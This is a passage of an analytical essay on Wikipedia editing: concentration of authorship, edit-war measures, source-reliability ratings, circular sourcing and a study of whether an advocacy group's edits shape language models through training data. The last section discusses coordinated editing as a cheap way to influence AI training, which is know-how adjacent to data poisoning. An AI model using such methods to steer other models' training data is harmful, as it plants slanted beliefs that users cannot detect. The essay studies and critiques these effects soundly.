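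Yun and colleagues then built a simulation in which past editing leads people to edit more, but they gradually lose interest. The simulation included no political opinions or clients, yet it produced a similar level of inequality. Concentrated editing can therefore arise without a campaign, although this doesn't prove that real concentration has innocent causes.

More recent figures look similar. According to *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026), accounts with at least 1,000 edits are about 0.08 percent of editors and make 61.14 percent of edits, though some of these accounts are bots, programs that do routine maintenance. *Teams without teams* (2026) examined the edit history of 52,437 medical entries, excluding known bots. About two-thirds of the nearly two million editors had made only one edit, and fewer than 10 percent had made more than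 five. None of these figures is specific to biographies.

*Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) compared subjects across more than 150 language editions. Small groups of editors dominated the entries on cooking and science as well as those on conspiracy theories and controversies. The busiest editors had their changes reverted less often than other editors did on cooking and science, but more often on conspiracy theories and controversies. Heavy editors of contested entries therefore seem to meet opposition, either because opponents watch them closely or because they make more provocative edits.

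There may be fewer people available to settle these disputes. Reeves and colleagues studied almost 25 years of the English edition and found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of governance work, including policy pages and requests for comment. I expect this to make a small organized group more influential in a close debate, but they did not test this.

### Whose text survives

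A count of edits gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new paragraph. Researchers can instead work out who wrote the text that is still in the entry. Suppose the entry on Varrold, the invented chemist, has 500 words and 40 edits. One editor wrote 400 of the words in two edits, and another made the other 38 edits, which account for the remaining 100 words. The first editor made 5 percent of the edits but wrote 80 percent of the text.

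In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia*, Anand, Arazy and colleagues (2021) measured each editor's share of the text in 864 English entries as they stood in January 2012. Under their method, a sentence belongs to whoever added it until other people have deleted or changed more than half of its words, so an editor can take over a sentence by rewriting it heavily enough. They found that editors who typically make small edits ("curators") end up with more of an entry than those who add large passages ("creators").

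This fits the Citizen Lab researcher's remark that professionals prefer small changes because those last longer. However, some of the pattern may come from vandals, who often paste in large blocks of junk that other editors promptly remove. The study's correlation of 0.873 is between the text shares that a mathematical model predicted and the shares that Anand and colleagues measured. It does not measure how strongly small edits are linked to survival. The paper's contributor counts are also inconsistent. It reports 219,811 distinct contributors to the 864 entries, which requires an average of at least 254 per entry, but it gives the average as 124.6.

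Text shares are misleading when editors delete text. An editor who only removes criticism has a share of zero. If an editor wrote 300 words of a 1,000-word entry and then deletes 500 words by other people, their share rises from 30 to 60 percent even though they added nothing.

### One account and Al Jazeera

The Cipher Brief's *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives* (2026) measured how much text individual editors had written in entries about Al Jazeera, the broadcaster funded mainly by Qatar's government. It found that an account called Cinaroot had written more than 40 percent of the current text of "Al Jazeera Media Network", nearly four times as much as the next editor. The account had also written more than 27 percent of "Al Jazeera English" and 68.2 percent of "Al Jazeera effect", an entry about the network's influence on Arab politics and media. It had made 71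 of the 83 edits to "Al Jazeera effect" since the start of the year.

Toby Dershowitz, a senior adviser at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Ashley Rindsberg, the founder of the organization NPOV, wrote the article. They say the account repeatedly moved or removed material that tied the network to Qatar's rulers. One edit moved the fact that four Arab governments had demanded Al Jazeera's closure in 2017 from an introduction to a section on controversies. In June 2024 the account removed the "state media" label from "Al Jazeera English", arguing that partial government funding wasn't enough to justify it. On one day in January 2026 it deleted 39,544 bytes of text on the network's funding, governance and editorial policy, which Dershowitz and Rindsberg estimate at about 6,500 words.

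Dershowitz and Rindsberg acknowledge that no public evidence links the account to Qatar, Al Jazeera or a contractor for either, though they call the inference of a link "strong". Some of their support for it is thin. For example, they find it suspicious that the editor paid $37 to read an academic paper, but people often spend more than that on hobbies. The article includes no comment from Cinaroot, Al Jazeera or Qatar.

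The Signpost responded with *Who won a 14th century battle* (Bri and Kolbe, 2026), which described the FDD as a pro-Israel lobbying group. The FDD calls itself a non-partisan research institute. Bri and Kolbe also checked the article's claim that Reporters Without Borders ranks Qatar among the world's least free countries for journalism. Qatar was 75th, in the top half of the list and 41 places above Israel. They still thought the edits "may well be worth studying".

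The article also says the phrase "primarily funded by Qatar" has been softened, but its own quotation from the current entry includes "primarily funded by the government of Qatar".

These mistakes don't undermine the text shares, which other people can recalculate from the page histories. Like the ADL's 91 percent, though, the shares need a baseline, such as how much of the entries on RT or France 24 their leading editors wrote. The individual edits are better evidence of slant than the shares are. Another account, which had spent years adding sourced material on the network's funding and leadership, opposed Cinaroot, but the article says Cinaroot has mostly prevailed.

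### How hard editors fought

Concentration measures leave out whether anyone objected. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, built a measure of controversy from mutual reverts, which occur when two editors have each reverted the other on the same entry. The formula is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

where Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the entry, Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made, and E is the number of editors who have been in any mutual revert there. The sum leaves out the pair with the highest value, so that a feud between two people doesn't make an entry look controversial. Taking the smaller of the two edit counts means that a fight between veterans adds a lot to the score, while a fight between a veteran and a vandal adds little.

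Suppose Ana has made 200 edits to an entry, Ben 120, Carl 50 and Dee 3, and Ana has exchanged reverts with each of the others. The three pairs have values of 120, 50 and 3. Excluding the highest value leaves a sum of 53, and there are four editors, so M = 4 × 53 = 212. Then Eva, who has made 300 edits, exchanges reverts with Ana and Ben, which adds pairs with values of 200 and 120. The 200 is now the highest value, so it is excluded, and M = 5 × (120 + 120 + 50 + 3) = 1,465.

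That would take the entry past 1,000, the threshold Yasseri and colleagues chose after comparing scores with human judgments. In January 2010, about 12,000 of the English edition's 3.2 million entries scored above it, and fewer than 100 scored above one million. The five most active pairs of editors often accounted for more than half of an entry's score, except in some of the longest-running disputes, where new editors kept arriving.

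Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) multiplies by the total number of editors of an entry, including those who never reverted anyone. If Ana's entry had 60 editors in total, its score before Eva arrived would be 3,180 instead of 212.

The measure is also a poor guide to who won. Yasseri and colleagues read a number of talk pages and found that debates usually ended when outsiders stepped in, people got tired, or one side clearly outnumbered the other, and rarely on their merits. The score hardly ever falls, so an entry that editors settled years ago still looks controversial. Because the formula drops the top pair, a campaign with only one persistent opponent or none scores zero, so Varrold's entry could have that score and still be badly wrong.

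### Does concentration mean bias?

Dershowitz and Rindsberg suggest an automatic review whenever one editor has written more than a set share, such as 40 percent, of a politically sensitive entry. Whether this would work depends on how often one editor writes that much of an entry in the course of ordinary editing. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 such entries are targets of a campaign, and that one account passes 40 percent in 16 of them. If one account also passes 40 percent in a quarter of the other 980, the rule will flag 261 entries, only 16 of which, about 6 percent, involve a campaign. The reviews might still be worthwhile if they took little effort, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that the editor was part of a campaign.

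A threshold can also miss a campaign completely. Suppose one person makes ten edits to an entry from each of 26 accounts, and 26 genuine editors make ten edits each. Every account has the same number of edits, so the Gini coefficient is 0, and no account made more than 2 percent of the edits. But one person made half of them, so the true coefficient is about 0.46.

A single diligent editor can also write most of a good entry, especially on a subject few people know about. In *Intellectual interchanges in the history of the massive online open-editing encyclopedia, Wikipedia*, Yun, Lee and Jeong (2018) call some English entries "dictatorial" because a few enthusiasts edit them heavily, but they also credit dedicated editors with much of Wikipedia's accuracy. The label sounds harsher than their data warrant, because the "dictatorial" group had about one editor for every two edits, and an entry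 would have the same ratio if 50 people made two edits each.

Political differences among editors may matter more to an entry's quality than the number of editors. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) estimated the politics of English Wikipedia editors from how much text each had added to entries on American liberalism and conservatism. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) and used the variance of these scores to measure how politically mixed an entry's editors were. Entries with more mixed teams were rated higher by a program that judges quality from an entry's content. The link was strongest for entries on politics and weaker for those on social issues and science. On talk pages, mixed teams argued at greater length about a narrower range of subjects and cited Wikipedia's rules more often.

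For political entries, a one-unit rise in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by 18.57. But one unit is the largest possible difference on this scale, between a team in complete agreement and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political entries was only 0.04. If the calculation used the scale as described, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12.

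Shi and colleagues checked their estimates of editors' politics with a survey, but the correlation with party identification was only about 0.35 among 28 people. The quality ratings also don't establish whether an entry is fair, since a slanted entry can be long, well organized and full of footnotes. Popular subjects may attract both careful writers and people with opposing views, which would link disagreement to quality even if the disagreement had no effect.

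The result is still evidence against treating a small number of editors as a problem in itself. Entries with more editors had lower quality ratings when the other factors in the analysis were held equal. Anand and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation between quality and how evenly editors shared the text. Neither study shows what would happen to a particular entry if more people edited it.

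Comparing the Croatian and Serbian editions gives some support to the idea that opposition among editors matters. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian and colleagues report that political divisions among Serbian editors appeared to be a strength, despite the risk of edit wars.

### A copy without the original editors

Comparing two versions of the same text is a more direct way to study slant. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares the Russian Wikipedia with Ruwiki, a fork of it that launched in June 2023. A fork is a copy that a separate group edits independently. Ruwiki's founder, Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, has said it aims to comply with Russian law.

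The researchers matched about 1.9 million entries by title and compared each Ruwiki version with the Russian Wikipedia original. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 percent of them, but those entries received 14.2 percent of the original site's page views. Counting only the altered entries would therefore greatly underestimate how many readers the changes could reach. Editors of the Russian Wikipedia also reverted one another almost twice as often on the entries Ruwiki changed as on those it left unchanged.

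Trokhymovych and colleagues sorted the changes into eight classes, plus a group for everything else.

| Class of change | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Reassigning occupied Ukrainian territory to Russia or its self-declared republics | 24.19% |
| Updating templates, references and geographical labels | 18.24% |
| Adding cultural, age and gender labels | 11.77% |
| Replacing terms such as "invasion" and "war" | 11.24% |
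| Removing notices that urged editors to take care | 10.37% |
| Removing or softening information about sanctions | 8.23% |
| Adding Russian legal information about medicines | 5.32% |
| Changing entries on LGBT rights and history | 0.48% |
| Other changes | 10.16% |

The classes on territory, wording and sanctions all concern the war in Ukraine and together make up about 44 percent. Several of the others consist largely of routine or automated changes, so not every altered entry should be called manipulated. The sorting is also approximate. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarized the changes, named the groups and judged whether each summary fit its group. After corrections, it rated 92 percent as fitting, but that figure partly measures the model's own consistency.

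The clearest change to entries about people involved Wikipedia's category for individuals under sanctions over the conflict in Ukraine, which Ruwiki's editors removed from 1,412 pages. A category is a short label at the bottom of an entry, so removing it barely changes any measure of who wrote the text. But readers and programs that rely on the label would no longer learn from it that the person is under sanctions. Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki's text.

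## Studies of citations and circular sourcing

An editor who loses an argument over a sentence can still get it removed by persuading other editors to reject its source. Since 2018, English Wikipedia editors have kept a public table, the perennial sources list, of their verdicts on the outlets they argue about most. One verdict can affect thousands of entries, including entries about people nobody mentioned in the discussion.

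### How editors rate a publication

The reliable sources noticeboard is a public forum where any editor can ask about a publication or reply to a question. Outlets that come up repeatedly go on the list with one of five ratings.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They may cite it for most purposes | The Wall Street Journal, CNN, Al Jazeera |
| No consensus | They decide case by case | National Review, Salon |
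| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may cite it for little beyond uncontroversial facts about itself | Daily Mail, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | They can't link to it, usually because of spam | ZoomInfo, Natural News |

To get a formal rating of a source, an editor opens a request for comment with four standard options, from generally reliable to deprecated. David Gerard, the administrator known for removing citations to poorly rated outlets, opened one about the news site NewsBlaze in September 2021. Five minutes later he wrote on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that editors should deprecate the site and remove existing citations to it. Wikipedia's rules allow editors to give opinions on requests they open, and people who propose a rating usually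 have a view.

An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then reads it and summarizes what the participants agreed on. This editor is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes, so three people who document an outlet's errors can prevail over ten who just like it. The 2024 discussion of the Anti-Defamation League drew 120 editors over two months. They downgraded the ADL on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict but still considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. The ADL called the downgrade part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it.

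Editors don't always discuss an outlet before rating it. In 2019 Wikipedia editors deprecated a group of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, someone later noticed that nobody had explicitly discussed 112 Ukraine. Editors fixed the mistake only because that person had reread the first discussion. A second discussion in 2020 reached a rough consensus that the broadcaster was generally unreliable, which is a milder rating than deprecated.

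Wikipedia's source ratings are not supposed to be absolute. According to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, context "matters tremendously" and a generally unreliable source can still be useful in some situations. For example, a person's social media posts may support routine facts about that person.

### What a rating does to people's entries

After a source's rating changes, existing citations to it stay until someone removes them. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor who tries to add a deprecated source may see a warning if registered, and the site may automatically revert the edit if the editor is unregistered.

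In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) showed that editors remove citations to a source faster after deprecating or blacklisting it. The median time a citation lasted fell from 146 days in the year before the decision to 45 days in the year after. The share of entries citing at least one such source fell from 0.95 percent before editors had a list of these sources to 0.17 percent in March 2022.

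The lifespans run from the day someone added a citation to the day someone removed it, so they probably leave out citations that nobody removed. The main analysis also excludes the Daily Mail and The Sun, because editors had debated their status several times. Those British tabloids publish a great deal about living people, so the result is weak evidence about the cases where a rating matters most for biographies.

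Under the policy on living persons, a contentious claim in a biography must be removed if it loses its only adequate source. Suppose three outlets cover a dispute between a mayor and a former aide. Two print the aide's accusation, and the third prints emails that contradict it. Editors who have never heard of the mayor then rate the third outlet generally unreliable because of its health coverage. Any editor may now delete the emails from the mayor's entry, but the accusation can stay. The mayor's denial can stay too, since people may be cited about themselves.

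An editor used ratings in a similar way on the entry for Alex Saab, a Colombian businessman, by marking several statements as unreliably sourced. The statements cited CounterPunch, a left-wing magazine, and Al Bawaba, a Middle Eastern news site. Another editor objected on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that CounterPunch was rated "no consensus" at the time, which called for attributing its claims, and that Al Bawaba was not on the list of rated sources. The outcome of the dispute would affect what readers learned about Saab.

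A campaign could exploit this by trying to win a discussion about an outlet's rating, which can change every entry that cites the outlet rather than the single entry at stake in a talk page dispute. The people affected are unlikely to hear about the discussion. However, it is public, and an organized group would have to persuade editors who care about the outlet for unrelated reasons.

### Counting where citations go

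The most-cited measurement of political lean in Wikipedia's sources comes from Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*. They started with 29.3 million citations in the English edition as of May 2020 and matched the web addresses to a database of news outlets' Facebook followers. An outlet's score is

S = −2a − b + d + 2e

where a, b, d and e are the shares of its followers whom Facebook classed as very liberal, liberal, conservative and very conservative. Moderates count as zero. If 20 percent of an outlet's followers are very liberal, 35 percent liberal, 25 percent moderate, 15 percent conservative and 5 percent very conservative, its score is −0.40 − 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 = −0.50.

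That is almost exactly the average Yang and Colavizza found, −0.51 on a scale from −2 to 2. They call this a "moderate yet systematic" liberal lean and found it in every broad subject they examined. After they controlled for other factors, biographies were only 0.04 points more liberal.

Yang and Colavizza could score only 16.6 percent of the citations, or about 4.9 million, but most of the rest go to books, journals, databases and other sources that aren't news. They put the number of news citations at 8.9 million, so their sample could cover around half of them, though it also includes some sites, such as YouTube, that aren't news outlets.

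Yang and Colavizza also had reliability ratings for 10.4 percent of the citations from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews at least ten headlines and five stories per outlet. They found no clear relationship between reliability and lean. Compared with citations to "mostly factual" outlets, those to "mixed" outlets were 0.20 points more liberal, those to "high" outlets were 0.09 points more liberal, and those to "very high" outlets were 0.16 points more conservative. Low-reliability sources looked slightly more conservative until they removed YouTube. Reliability and subject together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in lean.

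In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova and colleagues measured "reference need", the share of sentences needing a citation that lack one, and "reference risk", the share of citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources. Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, and reference risk stayed below 1 percent throughout. Biographies, which make up about 30 percent of entries, were among the subjects with the highest risk.

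Neither number measures whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, as Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the entry on Ines Varrold, the invented chemist, has 20 sentences that need a citation and 12 of them have one, so its reference need is 40 percent. The editor with the grudge adds the false sentence about fabricated data and cites the local newspaper. Now 13 of 21 sentences have a citation, so reference need falls to 38 percent, and reference risk stays at zero because nobody has rated the newspaper. By both measures, the entry is at least as good as before. Few readers will notice the problem, since only about 0.3 percent of page visits involve a click on a citation.

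*What did Elon change?* (2025) gives a newer count in its comparison of Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an AI-written rival. Sources rated generally reliable received 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9 percent and blacklisted ones 0.04 percent. These low totals suggest that most citations go to sources with no rating. But 21.8 percent of entries cited at least one generally unreliable source, so editors don't treat that rating as a ban.

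Editors also treat some sources as more reliable than their ratings suggest and others as less reliable. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a program that predicts a source's rating from how editors use it. In biology entries, editors treated the website Science-Based Medicine much like an unreliable source, although the list rates it generally reliable. In history entries, they treated the Jewish Virtual Library like a reliable source, although the list warns of partisan bias. Some of these mismatches may be the program's mistakes, but they are a reason not to infer how editors behave from the list alone.

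The ratings have less force outside English. In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) found citations to the Daily Mail in 181 language editions. Sources that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted were especially likely to appear in the same entry in other languages, perhaps because volunteers translate the footnotes along with the text. Of the Uzbek entries that cited such sources, 73 percent had started as translations. If English editors remove an accusation and its source, the accusation may therefore survive in a smaller edition, where a model trained on many languages can learn it.

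### What the counts miss

In October 2025, four researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation and one at Northwestern University published *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality. The Foundation has an obvious interest in how such studies turn out, but most of the guide's warnings are sound. The researchers point out that Wikipedia can only cover what reliable sources have already published. If 70 percent of the reliable reporting on a senator comes from outlets with mostly liberal readers, an editor who picks stories at random will cite those outlets 70 percent of the time. Only a higher share would suggest that editors favor those outlets.

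Yang and Colavizza measure lean from the midpoint of a scale, not from the average lean of the reporting that editors could have used. They show that Wikipedia mostly cites outlets with liberal-leaning followers, but not whether the editors or the news industry caused this.

The guide also separates bias from reliability. Wikipedia allows editors to cite a biased outlet if it gets its facts right, and expects them to attribute its opinions. A citation count doesn't show whether an editor cited a liberal newspaper for the date of a conservative politician's election or for an editorial calling the politician a menace. Ratings that vary by date or author also make the counts harder to interpret. Editors consider CNET, a technology site, generally reliable only for articles published before October 2020, and trust Forbes only when a staff member wrote the article.

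Johnson and colleagues advise against relying on a single outside rating system, partly because an outlet's stories vary so much. They also warn that citations near the top of an entry get more attention from readers. For a disputed biography, I think the best remedy is to read the cited stories. Checking thirty footnotes takes an afternoon and can reveal the kind of error in Varrold's entry, which would not show up in a count of 29 million citations.

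### The dispute over the ratings

Conservative critics say the ratings exclude their side. Olohan (2025), writing for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, says in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* that the list is in effect a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales, told Pirate Wires that the site presents the views of its most powerful users as a consensus and leaves out dissenters. NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reports that Wikipedia blocked Sanger from editing in June 2026 after he campaigned for reforms. By then, congressional committees were investigating allegations of bias on the site.

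*Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites* (Hoft, 2026) reports that Wikipedia editors allow 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets but only 2 of 75 right-leaning ones. It was published by The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site that Hoft founded and Wikipedia has deprecated. The result depends heavily on which outlets went on each list, and Hoft chose them. Wikipedia rates The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and The Daily Telegraph, whose editorial pages lean right, as generally reliable.

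Defenders say the ratings reflect accuracy. They can point to left-wing outlets that editors have also rejected, such as Occupy Democrats and Daily Kos, and to the reasons editors gave. When editors restricted the Daily Mail in 2017, the closing summary, quoted on Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Wales backed the decision. The Mail strongly contested it, and an editorial in The Times said the editors seemed to care less about accuracy than about the Mail's opinions.

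The ratings of Fox News are an example of how hard it is to separate accuracy from politics. In 2010 editors judged it biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for politics and science in 2020, citing its coverage of the pandemic and climate change. They also cited its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities, a claim Fox had apologized for on air in 2015. By June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on those subjects. These complaints are about facts, but critics can reasonably ask whether editors searched as hard for errors at MSNBC (now MS NOW), which is rated generally reliable.

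Existing data can't settle whether political bias affects how Wikipedia's editors rate news sources. Researchers who compared outside rating systems found that experts mostly agree about which news sites are trustworthy, but the experts may share the editors' politics. In Yang and Colavizza's data, Media Bias/Fact Check rated both The Guardian and Fox News "mixed", while Wikipedia's editors rate The Guardian generally reliable. This difference is only weak evidence of bias, because Media Bias/Fact Check reviews just a few stories per outlet.

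Accuracy alone could explain Hoft's gap only if the left-leaning list had far more accurate outlets than the right-leaning one. Suppose editors ignored politics, approved 90 percent of accurate outlets and rejected every inaccurate one. They would approve 37 outlets on the left and 2 on the right only if the lists contained about 41 and 2 accurate outlets, respectively. Researchers could check whether the outlets Hoft picked fit that pattern.

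They could draw the same number of factual claims from each outlet, hide its name, and have fact-checkers with mixed politics compare the claims with documents and recordings. They could then fit

rating = α + β × error rate + γ × political lean

to see whether lean still predicts the rating once accuracy is held equal. If γ is close to zero, the defenders are mostly right. If outlets with the same error rate get worse ratings when they lean right, the critics are. The outlets should include ones that editors have never rated, because editors may also be biased in which outlets they choose to challenge.

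An experiment would be more direct. Researchers could give editors the same file of errors and corrections from an invented outlet, tell half that the outlet leans left and half that it leans right, and compare the ratings they propose. A difference would be hard to explain except by politics, though editors might behave better in a study than in a heated public discussion.

I suspect both sides are partly right. Many of the rejected sites have published false stories, and volunteers with political views probably don't look equally hard for errors on each political side.

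### Circular sourcing

Wikipedia's reliability ratings apply to publications, so editors can learn little from them about where a publication got a particular claim. In 2023, an editor asked on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard what to do when a reliable outlet repeats something from an unreliable one. Another replied that if the BBC writes something, "their endorsement carries", even if the Daily Mail published the same information. This makes sense if the BBC checked the claim, but otherwise the claim gets a more reputable citation without any new evidence.

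The same thing happens in circular sourcing, when a reporter copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the reporter's story to support it. Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

In a well-documented case from 2014, an anonymous editor wrote in the Wikipedia entry on Dave Gorman, a British comedian, that he had stopped working for a while to go on a sponsored hitchhiking trip around the Pacific Rim. When someone questioned this, an editor cited an article in The Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, that was published in September 2014, after the claim had appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman said on his television show in November 2016 that the claim wasn't true. Because the story was false, the newspaper probably got it from Wikipedia, although the dates alone don't prove this.

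Gorman could correct the record on his television show, but most people have no such platform, and their own word may count for less than a newspaper's. In 2009 an editor gave 1991 as the release year of a Casio watch, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. People who checked with primary sources were repeatedly told the year was 1989, but the BBC's standing made the error difficult to remove. Editors restored the correct year only after a Las Vegas television station covered the mistake in 2019, which gave them a news story to cite.

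Repeating one source across several entries can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Pirate Wires accuses an editor called BootsED of inserting nearly the same sentence into several entries on Donald Trump, saying that his actions "have been described as authoritarian", and almost always citing the same Guardian article. Pirate Wires calls the result an "illusion of consensus" and quotes no reply from the editor. The complaint about repetition is fair, because five entries that cite one article provide no more evidence than one entry does. But this isn't circular sourcing, since The Guardian didn't take the description from Wikipedia, and its article quotes a Harvard political scientist who holds that view.

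In Varrold's case, copying could make one editor's accusation look like four independent reports. All four appeared in the first half of 2023, while the false sentence was online.

| Published | Report | Where the writer got the claim |
|---|---|---|
| February | Newspaper profile of Varrold | Her Wikipedia entry |
| March | Science news site's list of misconduct cases | The February profile |
| April | Magazine column on research fraud | Her Wikipedia entry |
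| May | Radio station's web story | The March list |

In July, a month after another editor corrected the entry, the editor with the grudge opens a new account, restores the sentence and cites all four. None of the outlets has a bad rating. A volunteer who checks the footnotes, as the rules require, will find that each source says Varrold fabricated data. A chatbot that retrieves the four pages will also find that they agree, and if it treats them as independent, it will be far too confident in the claim.

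The volunteer can check for circular sourcing by finding in the page history when the claim first appeared, then searching for any earlier publication that made it. In this case there is only the 2022 newspaper story, which reported that the inquiry had begun but not its result. Shared mistakes, such as the same misspelled name or wrong date, would be further evidence of copying. An older story may never have been put online, so failing to find an earlier source doesn't prove that the claim began on Wikipedia. For Varrold there is a quicker check, because the university published the result of its inquiry and none of the four writers cites it.

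## Training experiments on whether edits change a model

A language model might train on four reports that Ines Varrold fabricated data and retain nothing from them, because each text changes its weights only slightly. To find out what a model has learned from a text, researchers have to compare the model with one that never trained on it, or estimate what such a model would do.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, tested whether training on edits changes a model, using the work of a real group of Wikipedia editors. They concluded that the group's campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address". Their experiments support only the weaker conclusion that a model gets better at predicting text about animal welfare after a short training run on these edits.

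### 125 edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to entries on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and related subjects. The study covers 125 of their edits to 115 pages. Brazilek and colleagues say the edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's policies and have survived normal review by other editors. The edits change what an entry emphasizes, so someone who looks up a restaurant chain learns about its egg suppliers as well as its history.

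One of the three researchers, Alexa Gnauck, belongs to the group, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI, so the work should be checked closely. Gnauck's membership also gave the researchers a full record of the edits, which outsiders rarely have for a campaign run in secret.

The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare at particular companies or in politicians' records. They wrote another 90 about other matters involving the same companies and politicians, such as how many stores a supermarket has. If the edits influenced a model only because they were long or well written, they should affect its answers to both sets about equally.

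### Gradient similarity

Data attribution methods trace a model's predictions back to its training documents, often by comparing gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to change the weights so the model predicts the text better. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also improve predictions of the other. TrackStar, one of the two attribution methods in the study, ranks documents by how closely their gradients match a question's gradient.

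Real models have billions of weights, but the idea works with two. Suppose a section on hen welfare calls for changes of +3 and +1, and a question about hen welfare calls for +2 and +1. Their similarity is

(3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.99

A section on store locations that calls for −1 and +3 has a similarity of only about 0.14 to the same question. TrackStar uses this basic comparison with some refinements.

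Brazilek and colleagues took 36 pairs of sections from 31 pages that each contained both a clearly separate animal welfare section and an ordinary section of similar length. They computed the gradients with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. If neither kind of section had an advantage, about half of the top-ranked sections for each question would come from the campaign. Campaign sections made up 68.0 percent of the top five for the animal welfare questions. For the other questions, they made up 51.7 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

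That means the campaign supplied an average of 3.4 of the top five sections instead of 2.5. This lead is modest, given that the competing sections covered topics like company history and finances. TrackStar also can't show that Llama had learned anything from the edits. The researchers did not train Llama on the sections for this test, and the method scores any text, including text the model was never trained on.

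### Counterfactual influence

MAGIC, the study's other attribution method, estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document were missing from its training. The influence of document d on question q is

I(d, q) = L(q, trained without d) − L(q, trained with d)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 2.500 with a document and 2.503 without it, the document's influence is 0.003.

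The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model once without each document. With 236 documents in five different training orders, that would take 1,180 extra runs. MAGIC avoids them by working backward through a single run:

1. Brazilek and colleagues took Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned it, which means they gave a finished model some further training. The training set was 118 sections from the campaign and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and the model went through it once.
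2. They saved the state of the training at every step.
3. They traced the loss on the questions back through the saved steps, to estimate how much each document had raised or lowered it.
4. They ranked all 236 documents by influence, then repeated the process with the documents in four other random orders.

In all five orders, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions came from the campaign. For the other questions, only four to six of the top ten did.

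The researchers checked MAGIC's estimates by leaving groups of documents out of the training. The predicted and actual rankings matched perfectly in all ten runs (five for each set of questions). The researchers put the odds of one such match occurring by chance at less than 1 in 10²³, which seems inconsistent with a test on five groups, since five items have only 120 possible orders. But ten perfect matches are still very unlikely to be luck, so MAGIC probably measured influence accurately within this small training run.

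The campaign's sections were also a little more influential than the random passages on unrelated questions, so the paper's claim that the edits had no effect there is slightly too strong. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five orders, but it was 6 to 30 times smaller than the difference on animal welfare.

The most influential edits described specific, dated events. An edit about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and an advocacy group's complaint about slow progress reached the top ten in four of the five orders. Two others, one about a supermarket's pledge to switch to cage-free eggs by 2027 and one about a politician's record on a ballot measure and a farm bill, each reached the top ten in three orders. The least influential edits were mostly short notes on politicians' positions that mentioned no concrete commitment.

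If this pattern holds for biographies, a sentence like "In 2022 an inquiry found that Varrold had fabricated data" should affect a model more than a vague remark that she is controversial. But the pattern could have simpler explanations, since a short note contains less text to learn from and few of the questions may have been about politicians. Only one of the ten animal welfare questions the paper prints is about politicians.

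### Fine-tuning and perplexity

For the last test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 campaign sections and another on the 118 random passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity on both sets of text. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

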